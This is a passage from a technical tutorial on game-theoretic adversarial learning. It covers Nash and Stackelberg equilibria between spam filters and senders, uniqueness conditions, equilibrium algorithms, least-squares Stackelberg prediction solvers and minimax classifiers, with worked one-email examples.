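Both losses have the curvature e^f/(1 + e^f)², so they meet the equal-curvature condition. For spam, a higher score is good for the learner and bad for the sender, so the slopes of their losses have opposite signs and sum to between −1 and 1. For legitimate mail, both players want a low score, so the slopes have the same sign and their sum can approach 2. Legitimate mail, on which the players agree, therefore makes strong regularisation necessary, as the newsletter game with its rival conventions illustrates.

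Since half of that sum always stays below 1, the bound simplifies to

ρ_L ρ_A ≥ n · Σᵢ c_L,i c_A,i.

If every message matters equally to both players, all cost factors are 1/n, the right-hand side is 1, and the product of the two strengths must be at least 1. Unequal cost factors can make the bound much higher or lower. For example, if there are 400 messages and both players put half of their total weight on the same one, spreading the rest evenly, the product must be at least about 100. If they put half of their weight on two different messages, it must be at least about 0.75.

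The newsletter game is Nash logistic regression with one legitimate message and a product of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, far below the required 1. Its extra equilibria disappear once the product reaches 0.25, a quarter of the theorem's bound, so the bound is sufficient but not necessary. In tests on real email, the algorithms still converged to a single equilibrium when the product was a quarter of the bound.

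Setting the slopes of the costs to zero shows what the equilibrium looks like when the limits on the players' choices don't get in the way:

w = (1/ρ_L) Σᵢ c_L,i · yᵢẋᵢ / (1 + e^(yᵢfᵢ))

ẋᵢ = xᵢ − (n c_A,i/ρ_A) · w / (1 + e^(−fᵢ))

The sender moves every message in the direction opposite to the filter's weights, and moves it further if it has a high score or matters more to the sender. Legitimate messages are moved too, although few people consider spam filters when writing to friends. The filter's weights are in turn a weighted sum of the changed messages.

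### The Nash support vector machine

In Nash logistic regression, every training message has some influence on the weights, because the slope of the logistic loss is never zero. A support vector machine, another standard classifier, uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), which is zero for messages classified correctly by a large enough margin, so those messages don't affect the weights. The hinge loss also has a kink at yf = 1, so it doesn't have the second derivatives that the theorem requires.

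Brückner and colleagues therefore designed a smooth substitute, the trigonometric loss. For a fixed smoothing width s > 0, it is

- −yf if yf < −s
- (s − yf)/2 − (s/π) · cos(πyf/2s) if yf lies between −s and s
- 0 if yf > s

The loss is proportional to the score for a badly misclassified message and zero for a safely classified one. A piece of a cosine curve joins these two straight lines. With s = 1, a message exactly on the boundary between spam and legitimate mail has a loss of about 0.18.

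In the Nash support vector machine, the learner uses this loss with the true class, and the sender uses it as though every message were legitimate. The loss has the same curvature for both classes, (π/4s) · cos(πf/2s) for scores between −s and s and zero elsewhere, so the players' curvatures are equal again. The regularisers are unchanged. The equilibrium is unique for any s if ρ_L ρ_A > n · Σᵢ c_L,i c_A,i.

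### One email

A game with one spam email and one feature, x = 1, shows how the equilibrium affects a filter. Both players use the costs of Nash logistic regression with ρ_L = ρ_A = 1. The product of the strengths is 1, which just meets the bound, so there is exactly one equilibrium.

A learner who ignores the sender minimises log(1 + e^(−w)) + w²/2. Setting the slope to zero gives w = 1/(1 + e^w), so w ≈ 0.401.

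At the equilibrium, each choice has to be a best response to the other:

w = ẋ/(1 + e^(wẋ)) for the learner

ẋ = 1 − w/(1 + e^(−wẋ)) for the sender

Solving the two equations together gives w ≈ 0.346 and ẋ ≈ 0.803. At these values, the score is 0.346 × 0.803 ≈ 0.278, and 1/(1 + e^0.278) ≈ 0.431. The learner's equation then gives w ≈ 0.803 × 0.431 ≈ 0.346, and the sender's gives ẋ ≈ 1 − 0.346 × 0.569 ≈ 0.803, so both equations hold.

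The sender has reduced the suspicious feature by about a fifth, and the learner relies on it less than an ordinary learner would. The score is still positive, so the filter blocks the email. The disguise lowers the sender's total cost from 0.881 to 0.861. A stronger disguise would lower the score further but raise the total cost.

The learner gains very little from the equilibrium weight. Against the disguised email, its loss plus penalty is 0.624, compared with 0.625 for the ordinary weight. The gain comes entirely from the smaller penalty, since the loss on the email is slightly higher (0.564 instead of 0.545). With a single email, the filter has no other features to use, so the example shows how the equilibrium works but not how much a real filter might benefit. A learner who committed first would choose a weight different from both.

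### Finding the equilibrium by line search

With hundreds of messages and features, the equations can't be solved by hand. Brückner and colleagues offer two algorithms, both of which converge to the unique equilibrium when the conditions of the theorem hold.

One of them, which refines a method from the 2009 paper, measures how dissatisfied the players are with the current pair of choices. It uses the Nikaido–Isoda function, which compares a current pair (w, ẋ) with an alternative (w′, ẋ′) and adds up what each player would save by switching alone:

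Ψ = r₀[C_L(w, ẋ) − C_L(w′, ẋ)] + Σᵢ rᵢ[C_A(w, ẋ) − C_A(w, ẋ with ẋᵢ replaced by ẋ′ᵢ)]

Let V(w, ẋ) be the largest value of Ψ over all alternatives. V is never negative, because the players can always stay where they are and save nothing. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, where no switch saves anything. Finding the equilibrium therefore amounts to bringing V down to zero:

1. Start with the unchanged messages and any list of weights.
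2. Work out the alternative that saves the most for each player, given the current pair.
3. Take the direction that leads from the current pair to these alternatives.
4. Try the full step. If V doesn't fall by enough, shorten the step by a fixed factor and try again.
5. Move to the new pair and return to step 2, until the choices barely change.

In the one-email game, starting from the ordinary filter and the original email, the full step is good enough every time:

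| Step | w | ẋ | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.401 | 1 | 0.0278 |
| 1 | 0.401 | 0.769 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.335 | 0.769 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.335 | 0.810 | 0.0001 |
| Equilibrium | 0.346 | 0.803 | 0 |

At the start, only the sender moves, because the learner's weight of 0.401 is already its best response to the original email. The sender's disguise gives the learner a reason to lower that weight, and the sender then does better with a slightly weaker disguise. In other games, jumping all the way to the best responses can overshoot, and the check on V prevents this.

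The method usually needs only a few rounds, but each takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to solve a full optimisation problem for each player to calculate V for even one trial step.

### Finding it by extragradient descent

Extragradient descent avoids these inner problems by using only the slopes of the players' costs. If both players simply move downhill on their own costs at the same time, they can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Suppose the learner picks a number *a* and has cost *ab*, while the adversary picks *b* and has cost −*ab*. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). The pseudo-gradient at (a, b) is (b, −a), which is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so each step takes the players slightly further from the equilibrium.

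The remedy is to look ahead before moving. Write *a* again for the current pair of choices (w, ẋ) and g for the pseudo-gradient. Each round of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Take a trial step against g(a). If it leads outside the allowed choices, go to the nearest allowed pair instead. Call the displacement d.
2. Go only part of the way, to ā = a + td. Start with t = 1 and shorten it until −g(ā) · d ≥ σ‖d‖², where σ is a small positive constant. This ensures that d still leads downhill at ā.
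3. Return to *a* and step against g(ā), the pseudo-gradient at the look-ahead point. The step is γ · g(ā), where γ = −t · g(ā) · d / ‖g(ā)‖². Again, go to the nearest allowed pair if necessary.

The formula for γ makes the step γ · g(ā) exactly long enough to reach the flat boundary that passes through ā at right angles to g(ā). The current pair is on the near side of this boundary, and because the pseudo-gradient is monotone, the equilibrium lies on the boundary or beyond it. Every round therefore brings the players closer to the equilibrium.

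Each round of extragradient descent takes little computation, but progress can be slow. In the one-email game, with Brückner and colleagues' settings (σ = 0.001 and a shortening factor of 0.2), the first round moves only from (0.401, 1) to (0.397, 0.952), whereas the line search reached ẋ = 0.769 after one step. On real email, extragradient descent often took several thousand rounds, but neither algorithm was clearly faster overall.

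Both algorithms also work with kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two messages without listing their features. In that version, the changed messages must be weighted combinations of the original ones, and the players choose the coefficients. A real sender would still have to find a message that matches the chosen combination.

### How much equal curvature rules out

Brückner and colleagues call equal curvature "a crucial restriction". Two functions with the same second derivative differ only by a straight line, so once the learner has chosen a loss function, the adversary's can differ from it only by a constant and a multiple of the score. In Nash logistic regression, for example, the sender's loss on spam is the learner's loss plus the score f, because log(1 + e^f) = log(1 + e^(−f)) + f.

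An operator usually picks a loss function because it is convenient to minimise, but under this condition the choice also fixes most of what the model assumes about the spammer. For example, if the operator uses the logistic loss, the theorem does not apply when the spammer's loss is proportional to the score, or when it changes much more abruptly around the point where the filter starts blocking. Either case may be realistic.

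The sender's cost factors can still differ from the learner's message by message, so the model can include a spammer who cares most about messages that hardly matter to the operator. The transformation cost can also be chosen separately. Multiplying the sender's entire cost by a positive constant doesn't change which choice minimizes it.

The proof needs the condition because of the curvature matrix. In the one-message case, this matrix contributes (p + q)(ℓ″_L p + ℓ″_A q) to zᵀJz, where p = uẋ and q = vw. If the curvatures are equal, this term is a square times a positive number. If they differ, some values of p and q make it negative. The negative values can be large when the weights and features are large, and the regularisers then have to outweigh them.

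An operator who uses unequal curvatures loses the guarantee of Theorem 8, but the equilibrium can often still be unique. Suppose the sender's loss in the one-email game is simply the score, wẋ, which has no curvature. Theorem 8 no longer applies, but J is still positive definite for every w and ẋ, so there is only one equilibrium, at w ≈ 0.309 and ẋ ≈ 0.691.

Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, guarantee a unique equilibrium without requiring equal curvature. Their game lets players choose at random, but the argument also works for fixed choices. For each player, they multiply the smallest curvature of the regulariser by the regularisation strength and add the smallest curvature of the loss. The equilibrium is unique if the product of the two players' sums exceeds a number that measures how strongly each player's slopes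 react to the other's choice. This number must cover the worst case over all allowed choices, and it can grow with the size of the weights and features. A game that allows a wide range of choices may therefore need much more regularisation than under Theorem 8, where equal curvature already accounts for these reactions.

In their application, Rota Bulò and colleagues use an ordinary support vector machine, which adds a constant to every score and doesn't penalise it. The learner's regulariser therefore isn't strongly convex, and a unique equilibrium isn't guaranteed. They could have restored the guarantee by dropping the constant, as Brückner and colleagues do, or by adding a small penalty on it. They kept the standard form because they suspected that forcing a unique equilibrium might produce worse classifiers, and because an ordinary support vector machine has more than one solution only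 in quite restricted circumstances. They support this choice with test results but don't prove that the players would aim at the same equilibrium.

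## The learner commits first: the Stackelberg equilibrium

A sender who can inspect the filter doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the operator is aiming for. In the newsletter game, if the operator publishes a filter with a weight of about −1.09, the sender sees that convention A gets mail through and adopts it. With a weight of 1.09, the sender would adopt convention B instead, and the operator's cost would be the same, about 0.42. The costly mismatch can't occur, because the sender sees the filter before choosing a convention.

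In Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 model, the Stackelberg prediction game, the learner commits to a filter before the sender responds. They argue that an operator who plays a Nash equilibrium has no guarantee of doing well against a sender who can test the filter. Their model still assumes a rational adversary, who minimises its own cost given the filter. But the adversary doesn't have to predict the learner's choice, and the game doesn't need to have exactly one Nash equilibrium.

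### One optimisation problem inside another

To find the learner's best choice, one works backwards from the adversary's reply. Let B(w) be the set of changed samples Ḋ that minimise the adversary's cost C_A(w, Ḋ) for given weights w. The learner then solves

minimise over w: the largest C_L(w, Ḋ) among all Ḋ in B(w).

The adversary already knows w, so it has an ordinary optimisation problem. The learner's problem has two levels, because to evaluate a list of weights, the learner must first work out how the adversary would respond.

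The word "largest" specifies how to break ties. In the toy filter, say a spammer has only two options, which are to send the "prize" and "winner" message unchanged, for a score of 3.5, or to add "meeting" and "attached", for a score of 1. If ρ_A is about 2.22, the spammer is indifferent between them. The learner's logistic loss is 0.03 on the unchanged message and 0.31 on the padded one. Under the pessimistic rule, which Brückner and Scheffer use, the learner expects the padded message. Under the optimistic rule, the learner expects the spammer to break the tie in the learner's favour and send the unchanged message.

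Robert Jeroslow showed in 1985 that two-level problems are NP-hard even when every cost and constraint is linear. Brückner and Scheffer trace the main difficulty to limits on what the adversary can do. Suppose a feature can't fall below zero. As the learner raises the feature's weight, the adversary lowers the feature until it reaches zero, and then the adversary's response stops changing. The learner's cost can have a kink at that point, which causes trouble for gradient-based methods. General-purpose methods replace the adversary's problem with the equations its solution must satisfy, but Brückner and Scheffer note that these methods work only for small problems and may not reach even a local optimum.

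### One number per message

The problem becomes much smaller if the adversary can give the features any values and pays for the squared distance it moves them. For message i, the sender then minimises

c_A,i · ℓ_A(w · ẋᵢ) + (ρ_A/n) · ½‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖².

Any change to the message has a part that runs parallel to w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles doesn't affect the score but adds to the distance, so the sender leaves it out. The changed message must therefore be

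ẋᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw

for some number τᵢ. If sᵢ = w · xᵢ is the original score, the new score is sᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖². Setting the slope of the sender's cost to zero gives

τᵢ = −(n c_A,i/ρ_A) · ℓ′_A(sᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖²).

The learner can now minimise

Σᵢ c_L,i · ℓ_L(sᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + ρ_L · ½‖w‖²

over w and the τᵢ, with one such equation per message as a constraint. With 400 messages and 10,000 features, the sender's response comes down from four million numbers to 400.

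If the sender has the logistic loss, this response is the same as in Nash logistic regression. But at the Nash equilibrium the learner treats the changed messages as given, while here it accounts for how the messages depend on its weights.

The derivation requires the sender's loss to be convex with a continuous slope, but it doesn't require the two players' losses to have equal curvature. Its strongest assumption is that every list of feature values corresponds to some real message, so that only the transformation cost limits the sender.

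The smaller problem is still generally not convex, because it multiplies the unknowns τᵢ and w together. If the losses are smooth enough, standard solvers can efficiently find a point where no small change improves the objective to first order, but a better solution may exist elsewhere. The equilibrium algorithms in the previous section have a stronger guarantee when their conditions hold, since they converge to the only Nash equilibrium.

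### A linear loss gives uneven margins

In the simplest case, the sender's loss is the score itself. The slope of this loss is always 1, so τᵢ = −n c_A,i/ρ_A, and there are no equations left to solve. If every message matters equally to the sender, each score falls by the same amount, κ = ‖w‖²/ρ_A.

Suppose the learner uses the hinge loss of an ordinary support vector machine, which is zero for spam that scores at least 1 and for legitimate mail that scores at most −1. The learner wants these margins to hold after the sender's change, so before the change spam has to score at least 1 + κ, while legitimate mail only has to score at most −(1 − κ). With κ = 0.5, these thresholds are 1.5 and −0.5, and the sender's change lowers scores at the thresholds to 1 and −1.

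This is a support vector machine with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor proposed in 2003 in work on sorting Chinese documents. Brückner and Scheffer show that the game gives a reason for the unevenness. Spam varies more than legitimate mail, so it needs a wider margin, and the margin should widen when the sender can change messages more easily. As ρ_A grows, κ shrinks to zero and the model becomes an ordinary support vector machine.

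A linear loss also makes the sender alter messages that are in no danger of being filtered. The sender moves a newsletter with a score of −10 as far as an advert with a score of 3, because lowering the score by one point reduces the loss by the same amount at any score. With the logistic loss, the sender hardly changes the newsletter, since the slope of that loss is close to zero at −10.

The simplification requires both losses to be convex. When the sender's loss is the negative of the learner's, both can be convex only if they are linear, so nonlinear worst-case losses need a different treatment.

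### Squared losses

One version of the game can be solved to the global optimum. *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding, 2020) considers data from people who act in their own interest but don't simply want to fool the learner. The learner predicts a number, such as the quality score of a wine. Each training example includes the features xᵢ, the true value yᵢ and the value zᵢ that the data provider would like the learner to predict. A wine producer might want a 7 for a wine whose true score is 5.

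Given the weights, the provider chooses changed features x̂ᵢ to minimise

(w · x̂ᵢ − zᵢ)² + γ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²,

where γ sets the price of manipulation. As before, the provider moves only along w, so x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw. Setting the slope to zero gives τᵢ = (zᵢ − w · x̂ᵢ)/γ. Write α = ‖w‖²/γ and multiply the equation for x̂ᵢ by w:

w · x̂ᵢ = w · xᵢ + α(zᵢ − w · x̂ᵢ), and therefore w · x̂ᵢ = (w · xᵢ + αzᵢ)/(1 + α).

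The prediction is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one the provider wants. If the honest prediction for the wine is 5 and the producer wants 7, the result is 5.4 when α = 0.25 and 6 when α = 1. Large weights make α large, because small changes in the features then change the prediction a lot. As the weights grow without limit, the prediction approaches zᵢ whatever the wine is like. The learner therefore has a reason to avoid very large weights even though this model has no regulariser.

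Let X be the table of original features, with one row per example, and let y and z be the lists of true and desired values. The learner's problem is now to minimise

‖(Xw + αz)/(1 + α) − y‖², with α = ‖w‖²/γ.

The inner problem is gone, but the weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator, and the function isn't convex in general. Bishop and colleagues found the global minimum by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range in which the answer can lie. This requires solving dozens of semidefinite programs, convex problems in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021), by Jiali Wang and colleagues, reduces this to a single semidefinite program of almost the same size. It also converts that program into a second-order cone program, a simpler kind of convex problem,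 and this version could be more than 20,000 times faster than bisection.

The cone program has its own bottleneck. Setting it up requires all the eigenvalues of a matrix with one row and one column more than there are features. This is slow when there are many features, even if most of the data entries are zero. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoided the step with a change of variables:

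w̃ = 2w/(√γ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

Since ‖w‖² = γα, the new variables satisfy

‖w̃‖² + α̃² = [4α + (α − 1)²]/(α + 1)² = 1,

so they form a point on a sphere of radius 1. The old expressions also become simple, because α/(1 + α) = (1 + α̃)/2 and w/(1 + α) = (√γ/2)w̃. The learner therefore minimises

‖(√γ/2)Xw̃ + (α̃/2)z − (y − z/2)‖²

over the sphere. Inside the norm, the unknowns now appear only linearly, as in ordinary least squares.

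This is the stereographic projection that mapmakers use to relate a plane to a globe. Zero weights lie at the south pole and infinitely large weights at the north pole. A solution at the north pole would not correspond to any finite weights, but if the original problem has a best solution, the problem on the sphere also has one away from that pole.

### Why the sphere is manageable, and how fast the methods are

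A sphere isn't a convex set, so a method that moves downhill could in principle get stuck. Fortunately, there is an exact test for the global minimum. Write the cost as rᵀHr + 2g · r plus a constant, where r is the point on the sphere. Then r is a global minimum exactly when some number λ satisfies three conditions:

1. (H + λI)r = −g, where I is the identity matrix
2. ‖r‖ = 1
3. H + λI has no negative eigenvalues

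The third condition is needed because the first two don't always single out the solution. For example, when we look for the point on a circle closest to a given point outside it, the nearest and farthest points both meet the first two conditions, but only the nearest meets the third.

Wang and colleagues used an existing solver that mostly multiplies the data table by lists of numbers, so it can skip the table's zeros. They show that, for a fixed accuracy, the running time can grow roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero entries.

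*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) presents the most recent advance, a splitting algorithm that keeps two copies of the unknown point. In each round, the algorithm moves the first copy to lower the objective while keeping it near the second, rescales the second to lie on the sphere, and updates a correction term that pulls the two together. The first step uses the same matrix in every round, so the algorithm can factorise it once and reuse the result.

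The table gives running times in seconds for two sizes of artificial data. The dense data have 10,000 examples and 10,000 features. The sparse data have 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, with about one entry in 10,000 nonzero.

| Method | Dense, 2022 test | Sparse, 2022 test | Dense, 2026 test | Sparse, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone program (2021) | 97.4 | 991 | 30.1 | 342 |
| Sphere solver (2022) | 3.1 | 0.037 | 14.0 | 1.35 |
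| Splitting algorithm (2026) | – | – | 13.8 | 0.68 |

Both sphere methods clearly beat the cone program, but it's less certain that the 2026 algorithm improves on the 2022 solver. On the sparse data, Wei and colleagues measured 1.35 seconds for the 2022 solver, while Wang and colleagues had reported 0.037 seconds on an older computer. The cone program ran faster on the newer computer, so slower hardware doesn't explain the difference. Even in the 2026 tests, the 2022 solver was faster on sparse data with 90,000 examples and 30,000 features, taking 2.8 seconds against the 2026 algorithm's 9.0.

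The proof that the splitting algorithm always finds the global minimum also has a gap. Wei and colleagues treat every point that meets the first-order conditions as a global minimum, but the farthest point on the circle meets them too. In their tests on real data, the algorithm's objective value was within 0.01% of the cone program's, so the gap didn't show up there.

The real data included 1,599 red wines, whose makers want higher scores, and 1,338 insurance customers, who want the insurer to predict lower medical costs. The researchers simulated the manipulation according to the model. The tests therefore show how quickly the methods solve the game, but not how accurate the resulting predictions would be against actual wine producers or customers.

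The model is also specialised. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* called the results interesting but the setting "fairly narrow". The learner has to know what score each provider wants, and because the loss is squared, providers dislike overshooting that score as much as falling short of it. A producer aiming for a 7 is as unhappy with a 9 as with a 5, and a spammer aiming for a score of −1 would make an effort to raise a score of −3.

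### What commitment is worth

The one-email game shows the effect of moving first. As before, the sender's best response to a weight w satisfies

ẋ = 1 − w/(1 + e^(−wẋ)).

A learner who commits first minimises log(1 + e^(−wẋ)) + w²/2, where ẋ depends on w through this equation. The minimum is at w ≈ 0.290. The sender responds with ẋ ≈ 0.837, so the score wẋ is about 0.243. The table compares this weight with the two from the previous section when the sender sees each weight and gives its best response.

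| Learner's choice | w | ẋ | Learner's cost | Sender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight | 0.401 | 0.769 | 0.631 | 0.886 |
| Nash weight | 0.346 | 0.803 | 0.624 | 0.861 |
| Best commitment | 0.290 | 0.837 | 0.621 | 0.835 |

At the Nash weight, a learner who takes the email as fixed expects the score to rise at a rate of 0.80 as the weight increases. But the sender would respond by disguising the email more heavily, so the true rate is only about 0.59. A learner who knows this has less reason to put weight on the feature. The sender then has less reason to disguise the email and is better off too.

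As with the Nash weight, the small gain comes from a lower penalty, not from catching spam more reliably. The learner's loss on the email rises from 0.551 with the ordinary weight to 0.579 with the best commitment.

The learner's commitment must be binding, as in the earlier game between the operator and the bulk sender, because once the sender has settled on ẋ ≈ 0.837, the learner would do better by switching to a weight of about 0.357.

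More generally, if the adversary has exactly one best response b(*a*) to every choice *a*, the learner's best commitment is at least as good for the learner as any Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Let (*a*\*, *b*\*) be such an equilibrium. Since *b*\* is a best response to *a*\* and there is only one, b(*a*\*) = *b*\*. A learner who commits to *a*\* therefore has the same cost as at the equilibrium, C_L(*a*\*, *b*\*). The best commitment minimises C_L(*a*, b(*a*)) over all choices, including *a*\*, so its cost is at most C_L(*a*\*, *b*\*).

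The condition holds in the 2011 simplification. A convex loss plus a squared distance has a single lowest point, so there is only one best list of features. Several messages, such as two arrangements of the same words, may share those features, but the filter gives them all the same score.

When the adversary has more than one best response, the result depends on how it breaks the tie. Suppose a sender earns the same whether it shows restraint or floods the service. A lenient filter gives the operator a payoff of 3 against restraint and 0 against a flood, and a strict one gives it 2 and 1. A lenient filter and a restrained sender form a Nash equilibrium, because the operator prefers 3 to 2 and the sender gains nothing by switching. Under the optimistic rule, the operator can commit to leniency and get 3. Under the pessimistic rule, it expects 0 from leniency and 1 from strictness, so its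 best commitment gives it only 1.

The result also applies to the best possible commitment, but standard solvers may stop at a local optimum. An operator who can compute a Nash equilibrium can check for this by comparing the costs of the solver's weights and the Nash weights when the sender responds optimally to each.

### Strategic classification

The same order of moves arises when people want a favourable decision about themselves. Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters (2016) called this problem *Strategic Classification*. In their model, a jury publishes a classifier, and a contestant can then change its own features at a cost before being classified. The jury wants to classify the contestant correctly according to the original features. For a natural class of cost functions, they found efficient algorithms for computing a classifier close to the best possible. For general cost functions,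 they proved that finding even an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard.

An invented example shows how the contestant's response differs from the smooth ones above. A lender accepts applicants whose credit score reaches a threshold. Only applicants whose uninflated score is above 600 will repay. Getting the loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and inflating the score costs 1 for every 50 points. Applicants who are at most 50 points short of the threshold will therefore inflate their scores to reach it, and all others will leave theirs unchanged.

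If the lender sets the threshold just above 600, many people with 550 to 600 points get loans they won't repay. A threshold of 650 keeps them out. Applicants with 600 to 650 points can still get the loan by inflating their scores, so the lender makes the right decision about them. But these applicants now have to pay for the manipulation, even though they were already creditworthy.

People with exactly 600 points are indifferent, since reaching 650 costs as much as the loan is worth. Under the optimistic rule, they keep their scores at 600, and the lender makes no mistakes with a threshold of 650. Under the pessimistic rule, they inflate their scores and apply, so the lender wants a threshold slightly above 650. Any such threshold turns away a few creditworthy people with just over 600 points, but one closer to 650 turns away fewer. If there are enough people at exactly 600, the lender's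 loss keeps falling as the threshold approaches 650 from above and then jumps up at 650, so no threshold is best.

Pessimistic problems can therefore be harder to solve than problems with unique responses, but they also cover adversaries with several equally good options. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach; "bilevel" means two-level. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) considers limits on the adversary. Such limits can make a model more realistic, but they can also bring back the kinks that the 2011 simplification avoided.

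### Several learners and one attacker

Spammers usually write one template for many email services. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* models this with squared losses. All the learners choose their weights at the same time. The attacker then sees every model and designs a single change to the data that has to work against all of them. The learners play a Nash game among themselves, and together they are the leader in a Stackelberg game against the attacker.

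The attacker's best response again has an explicit formula. It is easiest to read when all k learners use the same weights. If λ is the price of manipulation and α = ‖w‖²/λ, the prediction after the attack is

(w · xᵢ + kαzᵢ)/(1 + kα).

With α = 0.25, an attacker facing one learner moves the prediction 20% of the way to its target. Against four learners with the same weights, it moves the prediction 50% of the way, because it makes the change once and benefits four times. An operator who assumes the attacker is targeting only its own learner will therefore underestimate how much effort a disguise is worth to the attacker.

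Substituting the attacker's response into the learners' costs removes the attacker and leaves a simultaneous game among the learners. These costs contain a complicated matrix inverse, so the paper replaces each learner's loss under attack with an upper bound that has two parts:

- the learner's loss on the data that the attacker would produce if it were targeting only the other learners
- a penalty equal to ‖w‖⁴ · ‖z − y‖²/λ²

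The penalty grows quickly with the weights and is larger when the attacker wants predictions far from the truth or can change the data easily. Each learner's fraction of attacked data also matters. The model assumes the attacker changes a test example with probability β and all learners know β and λ. The unique equilibrium described in the previous section belongs to this approximate game.

### When the adversary leads

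Liu and Chawla (2009) and Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton (2011) reverse the order, letting the adversary choose its change to the data first and the learner then pick the best model for the changed data. Brückner and Scheffer object that the adversary would reveal how future data will differ from past data before the learner commits to a model. This contradicts the usual idea of building a model against an adversary and leaves the learner with only a simple optimisation problem.

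The objection is strongest when the filter has to be ready before the spam arrives. It is weaker when an operator can inspect incoming mail before choosing a filter, although the operator then has to choose without knowing which messages are actually spam.

The learner can have an easier problem and still end up with a higher cost. If the sender leads in the one-email game and the learner sees the disguised email with its true class, the sender chooses ẋ ≈ 0.694. This is a heavier disguise than in any row of the table above, and the sender chooses it because a weaker feature leads the learner to choose a smaller weight, about 0.310. The learner's cost rises from 0.624 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.639. The sender's cost falls from 0.861 to 0.853, still above the 0.835 it has when the learner leads.

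## Exactly opposed goals and randomised play

The sender in the last two sections wants its mail delivered, and any harm to the operator is a side effect. In a zero-sum game, the adversary wants only to increase the learner's loss. Its loss on each message is ℓ_A = −ℓ_L, and the two players' cost factors for each message are equal.

The players still have separate penalties, one on large weights and one on changes to the data. Subtracting each player's penalty from the other player's cost makes the two costs add up to zero. This changes nobody's best response, because each penalty depends only on its own player's choice.

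### Why the uniqueness theorem does not apply

Theorem 8 of Brückner and colleagues requires both players' losses to be convex. When the players' goals are exactly opposed, ℓ″_A = −ℓ″_L, so both second derivatives can be nonnegative only if they are zero, which means the losses must be linear.

With the linear losses ℓ_L = −yf and ℓ_A = yf, the theorem does apply. The slopes cancel, so τ is zero and any positive regularisation strengths guarantee a unique equilibrium. But a linear loss is a poor measure of how well a filter works. One spam message with a score of 100 would more than make up for 99 that got through with scores of −1 each.

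The toy filter shows the problem with the logistic loss. The first half of the disguise, which lowers the spam message's score from 3.5 to 1, raises the learner's loss by about 0.11 per point. The second half, which lowers the score to −0.5, raises the loss by about 0.44 per point. Because each further point raises the loss by more than the last, a hostile adversary can do worse with half a disguise than with either none or a full one. A small change in the weights may then make the best response jump from no disguise to a full one, so an equilibrium in pure strategies is no longer guaranteed.

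An ordinary spammer gains little from lowering a score further once the mail gets through. Under the logistic loss, lowering it from −5 to −6 gains the spammer about 0.004 and the hostile adversary almost 1.

An equilibrium can still exist when the theorem doesn't guarantee one. In the one-email game, the transformation cost keeps a hostile adversary's total cost convex as long as the weight lies between −2 and 2, and there is an equilibrium at w ≈ 0.360 and ẋ ≈ 0.847. The hostile adversary disguises the email slightly less than the profit-seeking sender did (ẋ ≈ 0.803), because the email's score is still positive, where the learner's loss is flatter than the sender's.

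### Minimising the worst case

The usual approach to opposed goals is a minimax strategy. Many minimax models replace the transformation cost with a limit. The adversary can make any change δ from an allowed set U at no cost, and no change outside it. The learner then solves

minimise over w: Σᵢ [largest ℓ_L(w · (xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) among all δ in U] + ρ_L · ½‖w‖².

For a linear filter, this problem is convex whenever the loss is. For each fixed change by the adversary, the loss is a convex function of the weights, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. The learner therefore avoids the main difficulty of the general Stackelberg problem. Ties between the adversary's best responses don't matter either, because they all give the learner the same loss.

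Suppose a spam message has features x = (1, 1), the weights are w = (2, −1), and the adversary can change each feature by at most 0.2. The message's score is 2 − 1 = 1. The adversary lowers the first feature to 0.8 and raises the second to 1.2, which reduces the score to 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. In general, the largest possible drop is the limit on each feature's change times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6, so the learner doesn't need to search for the worst change.

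The weights (1, 0) also give this message a score of 1, but the adversary can lower it only to 0.8. The logistic loss after the attack is 0.37, compared with 0.51 for the weights (2, −1). El Ghaoui and colleagues (2003) derived a minimax classifier of this kind, in which each training example can lie anywhere in a box around its recorded position.

Globerson and Roweis (2006) considered an adversary who deletes features. In the toy filter, "prize" has a weight of 2 and "winner" 1.5. An adversary who can remove one word removes "prize" and leaves a score of 1.5. If both words had a weight of 1.75, the original score would be the same, but deleting either one would leave 1.75. The learner therefore has a reason to spread its weight over many words. Teo and colleagues (2007) extended the method to other transformations, and the resulting classifier is called the invariant support vector machine.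 According to Rota Bulò and colleagues, the changes it can guard against include adding and rescaling features.

Lanckriet and colleagues (2002) placed the limit on the distribution of the data instead of on single examples. In their minimax probability machine, the learner knows each class's mean and covariance matrix, which records how the features vary, separately and together. The learner minimises the highest probability of error that any distribution with those means and covariances could produce. In the geometric description by Brückner and colleagues, two ellipsoids, one for each class and scaled equally, grow until they touch, and the decision boundary is their common tangent.

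With a single feature, the ellipsoids are intervals. Suppose legitimate mail has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and spam has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The intervals meet at 0, which is two standard deviations from both means. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + 2²), or 20%, of either class can lie on the wrong side of 0. If both classes followed a normal distribution, the figure would be about 2.3%. The 20% bound is higher because the learner doesn't assume a particular distribution.

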